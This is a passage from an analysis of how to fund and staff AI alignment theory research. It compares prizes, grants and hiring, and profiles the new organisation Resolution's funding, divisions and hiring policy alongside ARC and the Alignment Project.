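The theorists still have to read what entrants produce. If each of the twenty sets of findings from Phase 1 takes a day to read and only two are useful, those two would each have to save ARC ten days to make up for the time spent reading. Prizes work best when a program can score the answers and the score measures something the theorists care about. If only the theorists can judge an idea, a prize adds to their workload.

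Grants suit longer projects that have no score to measure progress. The Alignment Project, created by the UK's AI Security Institute, is one of the largest funders of independent alignment research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which helped take the fund above £27 million. Resolution, some of whose founders ran the project, gives the total as £30 million. A typical grant is between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing resources and expert support. At £500,000 per grant, £27 million would fund 54 projects. The Alignment Project's grants cover fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

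OpenAI says its own researchers focus on work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It wants others to try ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI improves. In terms of the table above, an outside project is most useful when it does not share the insiders' assumptions. Grants are a good way to reach people who don't share those assumptions, because a cryptographer, for example, can accept one without leaving a university post or first adopting anyone's agenda.

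This distance also makes feedback slower. When Resolution announced its funding, it contrasted research at academic speed or in small nonprofits with the faster work of AI developers, and said it wanted to build a faster version of alignment theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at the AI Security Institute had bet on building up the field, and that Resolution was shifting the emphasis towards machines.

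### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution combines most of these options in one organisation. Researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent, bringing together work on debate and singular learning theory. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution has a large office in Berkeley and other researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

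Resolution later received a $160 million grant, roughly four times the size of the Alignment Project, from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. At $451,000 each, the middle salary in the philosophy advert, 60 people would cost about $27 million a year. That leaves a lot for computing, and Resolution does not plan any large training runs. The hiring condition may give its leaders a reason to keep hiring even when another person would add little.

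A handful of research directors will report to Irving, each with substantial freedom to choose their division's research, culture and staff. The areas he listed to 80,000 Hours were learning theory, scalable oversight (which includes debate), complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. The areas need not be the same size, and he thought even a few people could achieve a lot in one.

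Resolution expects researchers in different areas to solve each other's problems. For example, learning theory might show which equilibria debate training can reach, and complexity theorists might settle conjectures from heuristic arguments. If separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months, they would have six exchanges in three years.

Irving gave three reasons for not putting everything into the most promising line of research, even if time runs short. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns within any one area. A week before somebody trains a superintelligent model, people will probably still disagree about how much time is left, so nobody will know when to switch. And researchers who fear suddenly losing their jobs or resources will find it harder to work well.

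Resolution does not currently plan to hire researchers who need a lot of mentoring. The best argument for this is short timelines. Suppose, borrowing a figure from Christiano, that the time for useful work has a one-in-three chance of running out each year. A new hire who needs three months to become productive has a 90 per cent chance of doing so before time runs out, compared with 44 per cent for one who needs two years.

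On the other hand, Resolution acknowledges that new directions become more valuable as research becomes automated, and that fields have stayed inventive when generations of researchers mixed. The policy may not last in every division, since Gillen plans to recruit experienced researchers first and interns and junior researchers later. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, which describes projects for fellows working with a Resolution co-founder, mentions launching or revamping a fellowship programme. It also suggests very large bounties for high-impact work, which would reward successful outsiders somewhat as a start-up rewards its founders.

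Hiring only experienced people has another drawback. Resolution says a shortage of them already limits how many new groups funders can support, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. If a theorist would have had a 1 per cent chance of success elsewhere and has a 1.5 per cent chance at Resolution, Resolution gains 1.5 percentage points but the field gains only half a point. The agent foundations researchers, for example, are continuing an existing line of work. Gillen says they joined partly to see whether AI could speed it up, and does not know how much it will help.

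### When each option is best

| Option | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Another theorist on the same chain | The core has only one or two people, and the next step needs an idea that people could look for separately |
| A theorist on a different line | The new line could succeed if the existing ones failed, and could do so in time |
| An experimenter | The theorists can name a result that would change their plans, or the work is valuable without them |
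| Someone who turns theory into testable problems | Many experimenters are already at work, but few of their results matter to the core |
| An automation engineer | Many people would use the tools, and definitions are not what holds them up |
| A chief of staff | Research leaders spend at least a day a week on other work |
| Grants | The right experts will not leave their jobs, and they can work without much help from the core |
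| Prizes | A program can score the answers, and the theorists care about the score |

ARC's choice of jobs was sensible, since it met the condition for a chief of staff in August and has put several of its problems into a form that AI can work on. Its next researcher should probably look for structure in trained networks, because random networks already attract many outsiders. Debate has plenty of experiments on judges' accuracy but no measurement of how stable real arguments are, and it would gain most from someone who can design that measurement with the theorists. Developmental interpretability needs a mathematician who can connect singular learning theory to the noise in SGD more than it needs another experimenter to record the learning coefficient of a small network.

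### Whether one large organisation narrows the range of ideas

Researchers who share an office, tools, a funder and a chief scientist may also come to share assumptions. Resolution criticizes AI companies for this, and thinks their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It acknowledges that the same could happen to its own staff.

Suppose three independent lines of research each have a 10 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. If joining one organisation makes all three depend on an assumption with a 50 per cent chance of being true, collaboration would have to raise each line's chance to about 11.5 per cent to keep the overall chance at 27 per cent, which seems achievable. But if the assumption has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, collaboration can't make up the loss, because the overall chance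 can't exceed 20 per cent.

Resolution hopes that independent divisions, open publication and cooperation with smaller groups will prevent this. The guaranteed part of its grant includes a small budget to fund other people's research. The agent foundations team already disagrees with its colleagues in public. Gillen worried that automating alignment research might also make AI more capable, and wrote that joining did not mean endorsing everything else at Resolution. This shows that Resolution was willing to hire people who disagree with it, but not whether they will still disagree after working together for several years.

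Independence from AI companies should also help. In *Import AI 461*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the launch partly because an independent group can raise the alarm about what AI companies are doing.

Other organisations can also keep the range of ideas wide. ARC and RESI remain separate, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start new AI safety initiatives, which could give Resolution more rivals. However, a new group with the same funder would still depend on that funder's judgement. A funder who already supports Resolution will usually add more variety by giving the next grant to a theorist who thinks Resolution's shared assumptions are wrong.
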